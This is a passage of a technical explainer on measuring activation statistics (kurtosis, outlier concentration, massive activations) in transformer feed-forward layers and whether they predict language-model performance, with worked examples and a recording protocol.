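# Activation statistics in feed-forward layers as predictors of language-model performance

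## What feed-forward activations are and why they might track performance

Activation statistics summarize how strongly the units inside a neural network respond to their inputs. In large language models, many of these units are in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention layers. Anyone with access to a model's internals can run ordinary text through it and record the activations. They can then measure whether most values are near zero while a few are very large, how much of the total comes from a few units, and how many units respond at all. Researchers have begun to ask whether such statistics indicate how well a model performs, which would make it possible to assess a model without grading its answers.

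### From token to prediction

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks, and at each position it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Nearly all current models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. The vector then passes through a stack of blocks, and each layer in a block adds its output to the vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

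Each block adds to each token's vector twice. First, an attention layer moves information between tokens, so the vector for "bank" can take in information from "river" a few words earlier. Then a feed-forward layer (called an FFN or MLP in many papers) processes each token's vector separately. After the last block, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

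In its plain form the feed-forward layer consists of two matrix multiplications with a simple function between them:

FFN(x) = W_down σ(W_up x)

The input x is the token's vector, which most models first rescale to a standard size. W_up has one row for each neuron, and a layer typically has about four times as many neurons as the residual stream has coordinates. The function σ acts on each neuron's number separately. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The outputs of σ are the activations, and W_down converts them back into a vector of length d for the residual stream.

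Writing uᵢ for the i-th row of W_up and vᵢ for the i-th column of W_down makes the role of a single neuron visible:

aᵢ = σ(uᵢ · x)

FFN(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Each neuron contributes its activation aᵢ, which changes with the text, multiplied by an output vector vᵢ, which is fixed after training. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, multiplied such output vectors by the model's vocabulary matrix to see which tokens each one favors. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 layers, one vector raises the scores of "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". The size of a neuron's contribution is |aᵢ| times the length of vᵢ, so a large activation on a short vector changes little. Geva and colleagues ranked neurons by that product. Statistics on activations alone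 leave out the vector's length, so they can misjudge how much a neuron contributes.

Most recent open models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tested several, among them SwiGLU:

FFN(x) = W_down (Swish(W_gate x) ⊗ W_up x)

The sign ⊗ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Each neuron now has two input rows, and its activation is the product of the two results, which can be large and positive or large and negative. The output step is unchanged. To offset the parameters added by the third matrix, Shazeer cut the number of neurons per layer from 3,072 to 2,048. The gated model still predicted held-out text better than the ReLU one, with a log-perplexity of 1.636 against 1.677. Shazeer had no explanation for the improvement and credited it to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition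 Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models that have since adopted SwiGLU.

### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

Some activations in a transformer are far larger than the rest. An outlier dimension is a coordinate where this happens on most inputs, while a massive activation is a single extreme value, usually at a fixed coordinate and on a special token such as the first. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as one with a magnitude above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median. At a middle layer of Meta's LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found at most four among some 40,000 values, the largest near 2,000 against a median of 0.2. The square of 2,000 is four million, while the squares of 40,000 values of 0.2 add up to 1,600, so one massive activation can dominate any statistic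 built on squares or higher powers. They studied the residual stream, but feed-forward layers are also involved. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced the extreme values to one layer in each model, mainly to its feed-forward part, and *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) reports outliers among the neuron activations themselves, in a few shallow and deep layers.

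### Accuracy, perplexity and correlation

Accuracy is the share of questions in a test set, or benchmark, that a model answers correctly. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

Lower perplexity is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Because perplexity is computed from an average over tokens, it can be compared fairly only between models that are evaluated on the same text and tokenize it the same way.

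To relate an activation statistic x to a performance score y over a set of models, researchers mostly use one of two coefficients. Pearson's measures how close the points lie to a straight line:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Pearson's r runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks, so it responds to any steady rise, straight or curved. The choice matters a good deal for heavy-tailed measures. Suppose five models have values of 5, 8, 12, 20 and 3,000 on some statistic and accuracies of 50, 55, 65, 70 and 60 percent. Pearson's r is 0.00, because the one extreme value outweighs the others, while Spearman's coefficient is 0.70. The sign of a correlation depends on the performance measure, since a statistic that rises with quality correlates positively with accuracy and negatively with perplexity.

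Accuracy and perplexity do not always agree. On multiple-choice questions, the option with the highest probability usually counts as the model's answer, so accuracy depends on how the options rank, while perplexity depends on the probabilities themselves. A change that makes every option less likely by the same factor worsens perplexity but leaves accuracy the same. *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics* (2026) found that, in compressed models, Pearson correlations between the two ranged from 0.77 on HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, to 0.20 on BoolQ, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) showed analytically that the more accurate of two models does not always have the better perplexity. A more confident model has better perplexity only if its accuracy has risen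 enough to match its confidence. A claim that activation statistics predict performance therefore needs to specify how performance is measured.

An indicator that needs no answer key would be useful because benchmarks have several weaknesses. Once most models answer nearly every question correctly, their scores no longer separate them. Questions posted online end up in training data, so a model may repeat answers it has already seen. Running a large test set costs money, and writing a new one takes expert time. An activation statistic needs only text and access to the model's internals, so it can't be computed for models that a company offers only through an interface. Perplexity also needs no answer key and can be computed in the same run, so an activation statistic is worth having only if it adds something that perplexity misses.

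### Three versions of the question

One activation statistic is kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and more for heavier tails. The claim that kurtosis predicts performance can mean three different things.

The claim may be that, across a collection of models, better models have heavier-tailed activations. To test this, a researcher runs the same text through each model, computes one kurtosis and one performance score per model, and correlates the two. Each model supplies only one data point, and models from the same developer share so much of their design and data that they are hardly independent.

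The claim may also be that a single model's kurtosis tracks its improvement across checkpoints, which are copies the developer saves during training. A related comparison uses only the finished model and compares its kurtosis on prompts it handles well with its kurtosis on prompts it handles badly. Following a single training run keeps size and architecture constant, but many quantities in a network drift in one direction throughout training, and any two curves that both rise will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

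The causal question is whether changing the measure would change performance. Answering it requires altering activations in a finished model, or retraining the model in a way that prevents heavy tails, and then testing it.

Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others. If larger models have both heavier tails and better scores, kurtosis can correlate with performance across models without tracking it within any single model. Kurtosis might also rise with performance during every training run, yet start from such different levels in different model families that it would be useless for ranking models. It could be a good indicator without causing better performance, but a developer who tried to improve a model by raising its kurtosis would be relying on a causal claim that even a strong correlation does not establish.

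### Reasons to expect a link

Before training, a network's weights are random, so uᵢ · x is a sum of many small unrelated terms, and such sums tend toward a normal distribution. After training, a neuron that has learned to respond to text about drinks will stay near zero on most tokens and activate strongly on a few, which produces a heavy-tailed distribution. If better training produces more neurons like this, or more selective ones, the tails should be heavier.

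*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) provides related evidence from weights. It followed OLMo-2-7B, an open model with public checkpoints, through 4 trillion tokens of training and measured how unevenly each neuron's output vector scores different words. The median excess kurtosis of these scores began near zero, rose sharply early in training and then leveled off, with the highest values in the middle and final layers. Activation statistics may not follow the same course. If they do, they would be less useful as indicators, because they would level off while the model was still improving.

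The strongest activations also seem to account for most of the feed-forward layers' effect on predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token passes through only a few of many small feed-forward networks. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. That test left untouched one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai (2026) included it, in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the model needed 12 percent of its active neurons, up from 7.8 percent, to stay within the same loss. The argument that activation statistics track performance requires this share to be smaller in better models, which remains an open question.

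Neurons are a better place than the residual stream to look for such patterns. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the residual stream's axes, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, without changing the model's behavior, so a heavy tail along one of those axes need not mean anything. The neurons' axes can't be freely rotated in this way because the function σ acts on each neuron separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases, which suggests that the neurons' axes are meaningful.

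Another reason activations might track performance is that extreme values in late layers should affect the prediction, since few layers remain to rework what those layers add to the residual stream. In a 24-layer GPT-2, Geva and colleagues found that the dominant neurons' scores for the leading candidate token spread out to large positive and negative values in the last two layers. Small groups of output vectors, 1.7 percent of the total, accounted for these extremes. They fired mostly when the input was three tokens or shorter, or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the period at the end of a sentence. A heavy tail in the activations may therefore result from easy text as much as from a capable model.

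### Reasons for doubt

Many other factors affect the distribution, including the gate, which has an effect even before training. The product of two independent, zero-centered normal variables has a kurtosis of 9, compared with 3 for either variable. SwiGLU roughly multiplies two such variables, so a gated model can have heavier tails than a plain one even with random weights. Gated models are also generally newer and better, so a sample that mixes old and new designs could show a strong correlation between heavy tails and performance for this reason alone.

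The optimizer, which adjusts the weights during training, also affects massive activations. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026) varied weight decay, a setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. The peak size of massive activations was roughly proportional to the inverse square root of the weight decay, so quadrupling the decay would roughly halve the peak. In models that differed only in their random seed, the extreme values appeared in different coordinates, and the number of those coordinates varied from one to three.

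Maximum activations can differ between model families by far more than the models' abilities plausibly do. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured maximums of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B, which has about five times as many parameters.

Model size may be the hardest of these to set aside, because it both improves performance and changes the activation statistics. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the kurtosis of the residual stream grows with model size. In Google's Gemma 3 family, inneratom-ai found that the share of neurons a model needs for each token falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, while the number it needs rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. A statistic that only reflects size would still correlate with performance across models, but it would add no information beyond the parameter count.

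## Choosing which activations to record

"Activation" can mean any of several tensors (arrays of numbers) within one transformer block, and a heavy tail in one may not appear in the others. Before calculating any statistics, a researcher has to choose which tensor to record and which layers, tokens and text to record it from. They also have to settle some software details that can change the result just as much.

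### Four tensors

A gated feed-forward layer has four natural places to record activations. In the table, r is the residual stream as it reaches the layer, and x is the normalized copy of r that the layer takes as input.

| Tensor | Formula | Values per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | W_gate x | One per neuron |
| Gated hidden activation | h = Swish(W_gate x) ⊗ W_up x | One per neuron |
| Down-projection output | W_down h | One per residual-stream coordinate |
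| Residual stream after the block | r + W_down h | One per residual-stream coordinate |

The gated hidden activation multiplies each neuron's output vector, so it is the obvious choice for questions about neurons. The term "pre-activation" is ambiguous in a gated layer because the layer has two input matrices. *NerVE* (Jha and Reagen, 2026), a method for tracking feed-forward layers during training, uses W_gate x as the pre-activation.

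Researchers don't name activations consistently. *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning* (Osman, Merrett and Middleton, 2026) tests "MLP activations" that are per-layer hidden states. *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) introduces massive activations as "individual neuron activations" but records the residual stream after each block. Both papers specify the tensor in the text, but someone who reads only the introduction could easily mistake which one was recorded.

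The same extreme activation can look different from one tensor to the next. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fed five random tokens at a time to LLaMA-3.2-1B and followed the first token through the second feed-forward layer. One coordinate of the normalized input had a value of about 8.8, while all the others stayed below 2 in magnitude. The layer's output reached about 400. The growth comes from the gate. If one input coordinate has a large value z, each neuron's two input rows produce numbers roughly proportional to z, so their product is roughly proportional to z², except in neurons whose gate is negative, which stay near zero. In the limit of large z, one neuron out of 8,192 accounts for 99.98 percent of the summed squares of the neurons' contributions. The gated hidden activation therefore has a single extreme neuron, and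 the down-projection output has extreme values in the few coordinates where that neuron's output vector is large.

A finding about the residual stream can't substitute for a finding about neurons, because normalization rescales the stream before it enters the layer. Normalization divides each token's vector by its root mean square, so no coordinate can exceed √d before the learned rescaling, where d is the number of coordinates, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) show in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. With 4,096 coordinates the limit is 64, even if the residual stream contains values in the thousands. Yang, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs*, found that models with plain feed-forward layers had very large residual-stream values but only modest inputs to the matrices inside each block. Gated models also had spikes in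 the input to W_down.

### Layers and relative depth

Layer 24 is the last layer of one model and three quarters of the way through another. Relative depth puts models on a common scale:

relative depth = (ℓ − 1) / (L − 1)

Here ℓ is the layer's number, counting from 1, and L is the number of layers, so relative depth ranges from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last. "Late" can then have a fixed meaning, such as a relative depth above 0.75.

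Layers at the same relative depth in different models may do different work. Sun, Canziani and colleagues found that in Llama 2 7B, the second of 32 feed-forward layers adds the massive activations to the residual stream, and the 31st removes them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 feed-forward layers, the seventh adds them, at a relative depth of 0.17 rather than 0.03, and the last two remove them. A late feed-forward layer may therefore have an extreme output because it is cancelling an earlier one, while the residual stream just after it looks ordinary. Averaging the residual stream over the last eight layers of Llama 2 7B would mix six layers that have massive activations with two that don't.

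The gated hidden activations spike in the early and late layers, according to Yang and colleagues, whereas the residual stream carries its extreme values through the many layers in between. Shi and colleagues report that the affected token's vector hardly changes across those layers, so pooling the residual stream over all layers counts the same extreme values many times.

Some models depart from this pattern. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) found that the largest values keep growing with depth in Gemma-2-2B and several Gemma 3 models, possibly because these models normalize both before and after each layer. In Pythia, a family of open models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues found that the first one to three layers and the last one or two behave differently from the rest. The fraction of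 the depth that these layers occupy depends on the model's size, since two layers are a sixth of a 12-layer model but an eighteenth of a 36-layer one. It is safest to record every layer and report both its relative depth and its distance from the end.

### Massive activations at the first token

The first token in a text usually has the most extreme activations. In 2024 Sun and colleagues measured peak residual-stream activations of 1,264 in LLaMA2-13B, 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B and more than 15,000 in LLaMA2-70B. The median activations in the first two models were 0.4 and 0.3. In LLaMA2-13B the massive activations appeared only at the first token. In LLaMA2-7B they also appeared at the first period or newline, and in Mixtral they also appeared at other punctuation and at words such as "and" and "of".

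Almost any token produces massive activations when it comes first in a text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues tried every vocabulary item in first position in seven Llama and Qwen models, and between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them produced massive activations. They attribute this to the first token having no earlier tokens to attend to, which reduces attention to the same fixed linear map in every text. That map pushes the token's vector toward the direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies. The resulting values are almost constant. Sun and colleagues reported that the largest one in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 over 100 sequences, with a standard deviation of 141, so it carries very little information about the text.

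One such value can determine the kurtosis of an entire recording. Take 512 tokens with 4,096 coordinates each, or N = 2,097,152 values, all drawn from a standard normal distribution. Their kurtosis is 3. Now set one value to 1,000. The mean is still practically zero, and the two moments become:

mean square ≈ 1 + 1,000² / N ≈ 1.477

mean fourth power ≈ 3 + 1,000⁴ / N ≈ 476,840

kurtosis ≈ 476,840 / 1.477² ≈ 219,000

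The other 2,097,151 values haven't changed, and leaving out the one affected token brings the kurtosis back to 3. The kurtosis also depends on the length of the text. If the same spike occurs in a text of 4,096 tokens, the kurtosis is about 53,000, so a researcher who uses longer passages would report a much lighter tail for the same model.

In some models, massive activations appear only when the tokenizer puts a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token in front of the text, which is optional in many tokenizers. Sun and colleagues left the token out by default, and adding it to the LLaMA2 models they checked did not move the massive activations. Owen and colleagues tested a wider set of models with and without the token, and found that Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had massive activations only with it. A comparison of residual streams recorded without the token would therefore show heavy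 tails in LLaMA2 and much lighter ones in Gemma 2 because of the setting. Omitting the token also worsened perplexity in every Gemma model Owen and colleagues tested, which suggests that recordings made without it don't show those models in their normal state.

Dropping the first position may not remove all massive activations, since delimiters can carry them too. Owen and colleagues also found them at ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold" in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. A kurtosis value therefore cannot be interpreted unless its author reports whether it includes the BOS token, the first ordinary token and any later tokens with massive activations.

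### Which other tokens to include

Recording activations at every token of a fixed text gives the most data and gives every model the same input. The last token of a prompt yields only one vector per question, but it is the only prompt token that can draw on the whole prompt, and the model predicts the first token of its answer from it. Generated tokens best reflect what the model does in use, but each model writes different text of a different length, so the statistics mix properties of the model with properties of that text.

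A token's position in the passage also affects activation statistics. Jha and Reagen divided tokens into early, middle and late groups in small GPT-2 models and estimated how many independent directions the activations in each group effectively used. The groups barely differed before the nonlinearity, but after it the activations of late tokens used up to 125 percent more directions than those of early tokens, mostly in the deeper layers. Passages should therefore have similar lengths in every model and condition.

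### Text, tokenizer and chat template

A general corpus, such as a sample of web pages and books, suits comparisons across models. Benchmark questions let researchers compare the activations on each question with the model's answer. But these questions are often short and share a fixed format. Geva and colleagues found extreme scores mostly on very short inputs and easily guessed tokens, so a high value on a benchmark may reflect its format.

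The amount of text needed depends on the statistic. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues used 10 sequences and estimated a standard error of about 2 percent for the ratio of the largest activation to the median. That ratio is unusually stable because massive activations are nearly constant. Ten sequences may not give the same precision for neurons that respond to one topic, because that topic may not appear in them.

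Tokenizers complicate comparisons between models because they split the same passage into different numbers of tokens. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Qwen2.5 has one of about 152,000, so 512 tokens may cover more text in Qwen2.5. Using the same text for every model, rather than the same number of tokens, avoids this problem. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, a survey of 27 checkpoints.

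Models tuned for conversation take input in a chat template, which wraps each message in markers for the speaker and the start of a turn. The template changes the first tokens of the input and often makes the last prompt token the same marker for every question. Tuning can also change which tokens have extreme values. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations disappeared from the newline token in Mixtral-8x7B after tuning. A comparison between a base model and its chat version should use plain text for both and test the template in a separate run.

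### Numerical precision

The 16-bit format float16 can't represent numbers above about 65,500. Some activations in Gemma 3 models exceed that limit and become infinities, so Owen and colleagues ran the Gemma 3 models in float32. Bfloat16, another 16-bit format, has a much larger range but keeps only two or three significant digits, so near 2,000 it can store only multiples of 8.

Kurtosis makes the problem worse because it requires fourth powers. In float16, any value of 16 or more overflows when raised to the fourth power. Float32 is too imprecise for the running total. A single activation of 1,000 brings the sum to at least a trillion, and adding 81, the fourth power of 3, then leaves it unchanged. The sums should be in float64, whatever format the model runs in.

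Quantized models, whose weights or activations are rounded to a few bits, are unsuitable for recording activations unless the study is about them. When Yang and colleagues rounded the inputs of only the four most spike-prone modules of Mistral-7B to 8 bits, the model's perplexity rose from 8.35 to 69.45.

### Routed experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only some of the experts, so neurons in the other experts have no activation for that token. Recording zeros for those neurons inflates the kurtosis. If 8 of 128 experts are active and their activations have a mean of zero and a kurtosis of 3, adding zeros for the other 120 raises the kurtosis to 3 × 128/8 = 48.

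Pooling only the active experts avoids this but can hide which experts produce the extreme values. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small subset of experts consistently produces extreme down-projection outputs. In one model, the values grew through expert 68 in the first layer, expert 92 in the second and expert 82 in the third. Recording each expert separately shows where the extreme values come from, as long as the records include how many tokens each expert received. An expert that is active for every token also needs its own record.

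### A recording protocol

The following procedure suits a comparison of neurons across open models.

1. Write down the model's exact name and revision and the versions of the software. Load the weights without quantization, in bfloat16 or, if the developer released them that way, in float32.
2. Draw 500 passages of 3,000 characters from a public corpus with a fixed random seed, and publish the list. Give every model the same passages and tokenize them with its own tokenizer.
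3. Run each passage separately, which avoids padding. Include the BOS token if the developer trained the model with one, and leave out the chat template.
4. Attach a hook, a function that runs whenever a chosen part of the model does, to the down projection in every layer. Its input is the gated hidden activation and its output is the down-projection output, so one hook captures both tensors.
5. For each neuron, add up the first four powers of its activation in float64. Saving every value instead would take about 260 gigabytes for a model with 32 layers of 11,008 neurons, so keep complete vectors only for a random sample of tokens, for measures that require ranking.
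6. Keep separate sums for the BOS token, the first ordinary token, any later tokens with massive activations in the residual stream, and all remaining tokens. In a mixture-of-experts model, also keep them separate by expert, without filling in zeros.
7. Calculate each statistic for every layer, with and without the special tokens. Repeat the calculation on two random halves of the passages and report how far the results differ.

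## Calculating kurtosis, outlier concentration and related measures

The activations recorded from one layer form a table with a row for each token and a column for each neuron. A researcher can calculate kurtosis down a column, along a row, over the whole table or from a summary of each column. Papers use the name "kurtosis" for all four, although the results can differ by a factor of 200 on the same data. Below, aₜᵢ is the activation of neuron i on token t, N is the number of tokens and n is the number of neurons.

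### Three quantities called kurtosis

For a list of numbers x with mean x̄,

kurtosis = mean((x − x̄)⁴) / [mean((x − x̄)²)]²

Multiplying every number by the same factor does not change the kurtosis. Some authors subtract 3 from it and call the result kurtosis too. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* does this, so a value of 2 in that paper would be 5 in most others.

Neuron kurtosis is the kurtosis of one column. It measures selectivity, so it is high for a neuron that responds only to, for example, text about drinks. *CRANE* (2026) applies the idea to scores of each neuron's relevance to the output, to find neurons whose scores have heavier tails in one language than in others. Researchers average neuron kurtosis over the columns to get one number for a layer, as *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (Muhtar, Song and colleagues, 2026) does for layer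 outputs.

Token kurtosis is the kurtosis of one row, and it measures how unequal the neurons' activations are on a single token. *From Attention to Activation* calculates it at every position and layer of the residual stream and then averages the results. A pooled version treats all N × n activations as one list, which mixes differences between neurons with differences between tokens.

He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, first reduce each column to its root mean square (RMS) and then compare the columns:

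sᵢ = √( (1/N) Σₜ aₜᵢ² )

RMS kurtosis = mean(sᵢ⁴) / [mean(sᵢ²)]²

This version doesn't subtract a mean. It equals 1 when every neuron has the same RMS and approaches n when one neuron dominates, so a layer without outliers scores about 1 rather than 3. He et al. apply it to the residual stream, whose coordinates they call neurons. In models with 768 coordinates, they report peaks during training of more than 10,000 times the initial value. RMS kurtosis can't grow that much when it can only range from 1 to 768, so their plots probably show RMS kurtosis minus 1.

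### How the three can disagree

If a table of 1,000 tokens by 1,000 neurons is filled with draws from a standard normal distribution and 1,000 of its million entries are then increased by 30, the results depend on which entries are increased.

| Where the large values are | Neuron kurtosis (average) | Token kurtosis (average) | Pooled kurtosis | RMS kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In one neuron, on every token | 3 | 225 | 225 | 225 |
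| In a different neuron on each token | 225 | 225 | 225 | 1 |
| In every neuron, on one token | 225 | 3 | 225 | 1 |

Pooled kurtosis can't distinguish these cases because it doesn't depend on where the values are in the activation matrix. RMS kurtosis detects only the neuron whose activations are always large, which corresponds to an outlier dimension. Neuron kurtosis misses that case because a normally distributed column keeps its shape when shifted by a constant.

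Muhtar and colleagues found lower average neuron kurtosis in deep layers than in early ones, and concluded that outlier features don't drive the growth of variance with depth. But a coordinate that is large on every token hardly affects that average, so this measurement can't rule out such coordinates. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) treats high kurtosis in individual channels as a sign of systematic outliers, so the same caution applies to its results.

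High neuron kurtosis is also ambiguous, since it can come from selective neurons or from a few tokens that are extreme in every neuron. Random projections, which are randomly weighted sums of all the neurons, help separate the two. They average out spikes that occur in different neurons on different tokens, but they preserve a token that is extreme in every neuron. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested this on ESM3, a protein model. The kurtosis of individual coordinates had a correlation of 0.97 with that of random projections, which suggests that whole tokens, rather than selective coordinates, produced the heavy tails there. The same test would be easy to run on a language model's neurons.

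### Outlier concentration, counts and ratios

Several simpler measures describe inequality between neurons on one token, or between their RMS values.

Outlier concentration is the share of the total squared activation, often called energy, that belongs to the largest few units:

outlier concentration = (sum of the largest 1% of the aᵢ²) / (sum of all the aᵢ²)

*Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports it alongside kurtosis for the layers of BERT-base, an older model with 110 million parameters.

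A threshold count is the number of activations above some cutoff. The count depends on the overall scale of a model's activations if the cutoff is fixed, but not if the cutoff is a multiple of the median. Sun and colleagues' definition of a massive activation uses both kinds of cutoff.

The second outlier metric from He and colleagues is the maximum-to-median ratio. For each token, they divide the largest absolute activation by the median absolute activation, then usually average the result over tokens. The ratio is at least 1 and has no upper limit. In their experiments, it correlated strongly with RMS kurtosis. It works well for the residual stream but can fail for neurons in a ReLU model, because the median is zero whenever more than half the neurons are inactive.

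The crest factor divides the largest absolute activation by the RMS, which avoids dividing by a median that could be zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, use it to flag activations that will be hard to round to four bits. They treat it as a warning sign rather than a predictor of benchmark scores, since it describes only the largest value.

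Suppose that on one token 999 neurons have a magnitude of 1 and one has a magnitude of 30. Treating the mean as zero gives:

mean square = (999 + 900) / 1,000 = 1.899

mean fourth power = (999 + 810,000) / 1,000 ≈ 811

kurtosis ≈ 811 / 1.899² ≈ 225

share of energy in the largest neuron = 900 / 1,899 ≈ 47%

Dividing the width by this kurtosis gives an effective number of neurons:

effective number = n / kurtosis = (Σ aᵢ²)² / Σ aᵢ⁴ = 1,000 / 225 ≈ 4.4

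If m neurons are equally active and the rest are inactive, the effective number is m. The activity in the example is therefore about as concentrated as if four or five neurons shared it equally.

The next table compares this example with 1,000 draws from a normal distribution and with an example in which ten neurons, each with a magnitude of about 9.5, share the same extra energy.

| Measure | One neuron at 30 | Ten neurons at 9.5 | Normal distribution |
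|---|---|---|---|
| Kurtosis | 225 | 23 | 3 |
| Effective number of neurons | 4.4 | 44 | 333 |
| Outlier concentration, top 1% | 48% | 48% | 8% |
| Maximum-to-median ratio | 30 | 9.5 | about 5 |
| Crest factor | 22 | 6.9 | about 3.4 |

Outlier concentration is the same in the first two columns because it depends on the combined energy of the top 1 percent of neurons, here ten of 1,000, and not on how that energy is divided among them. Kurtosis differs by a factor of ten, so reporting both measures lets readers distinguish a single dominant neuron from a small group.

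Measures that compare neurons with one another can change even when the model's behavior doesn't. In a gated layer, multiplying one neuron's row of W_up by 10 and dividing its output vector by 10 leaves the layer's output the same but makes that neuron's activations ten times as large. Multiplying each activation by the length of its neuron's output vector before calculating the statistic removes the problem. Neuron kurtosis doesn't need this correction, since rescaling a column leaves its kurtosis unchanged.

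### Why wider models score higher

If one neuron holds a share f of the energy and many others divide the rest thinly, the fourth powers of the others are negligible, and

kurtosis ≈ f² × n

With f fixed at 47.4 percent, kurtosis is about 225 for a layer of 1,000 neurons, 900 for 4,000 and 2,500 for 11,008, the width of a feed-forward layer in LLaMA2-7B. Kurtosis rises with width even though the inequality is the same. The effective number stays at about 1/f², or 4.4.

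The opposite happens when no neuron dominates. Normally distributed activations have a kurtosis of 3 at any width, but their effective number is n/3, which grows with the width n. Each measure depends on width in some cases, so a comparison between models of different widths should give both. The maximum-to-median ratio is less sensitive to width. For normal activations, it rises only from about 5 to 6 as the width increases from 1,000 to 10,000.

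*From Attention to Activation* derived the dependence on width for a simple model of the residual stream, in which a vector with D coordinates is standard normal noise plus an outlier of size α in one coordinate. If α stays fixed while D grows, the kurtosis tends to 3, because the outlier becomes a negligible part of the whole. If α equals D, the result is

kurtosis = D − 4 + 12/D − 6/D²

which is practically D for any realistic model. The conclusion that larger models have higher kurtosis thus depends on outliers growing along with the width. The paper calls α = D a conservative assumption, since the largest first-token activations in its own GPT-2-style models exceeded the width at every size, from 1,856 at a width of 512 to 56,798 at a width of 2,048.

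The paper also measured average token kurtosis in these models. The last column below divides the value for later tokens by the width.

| Parameters | Width | Perplexity | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, later tokens | Later tokens ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 31.9 | 314 | 78 | 0.15 |
| 130 million | 768 | 22.9 | 515 | 142 | 0.18 |
| 350 million | 1,024 | 16.4 | 820 | 162 | 0.16 |
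| 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 13.4 | 1,657 | 352 | 0.17 |

Kurtosis rises at every step as perplexity improves, so the two are perfectly correlated by rank. For later tokens, though, dividing kurtosis by the width removes nearly all of the increase. At the first token, the ratio still rises from 0.61 to 0.81, so the energy there becomes more concentrated in larger models.

Feed-forward neurons show a similar pattern. Sathyanarayanan and Xu measured the gated hidden activation, excluding the first position. Excess kurtosis was 333 in Qwen3-1.7B, 459 in Qwen3-4B and 765 in Qwen3-8B, and the average crest factor was 28, 33 and 39. The largest neuron's share of the energy is the square of the crest factor divided by the number of neurons per layer, which is 6,144, 9,728 and 12,288 in these models. This share is roughly 13, 11 and 12 percent, so it stays about the same even though excess kurtosis more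 than doubles. Sathyanarayanan and Xu obtained these figures with synthetic lists of random tokens and found similar results with ordinary Wikipedia text.

### Spectral measures

All the measures so far treat neurons separately, so they can't detect neurons that duplicate one another. If 1,000 neurons have the same RMS, RMS kurtosis is 1 and the effective number is 1,000, even if all of them rise and fall together and carry only one signal. Spectral measures take such correlations into account. They start from the covariance matrix, an n × n table of how each pair of neurons varies together:

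Σ = (1/(N − 1)) Σₜ (aₜ − μ)(aₜ − μ)ᵀ

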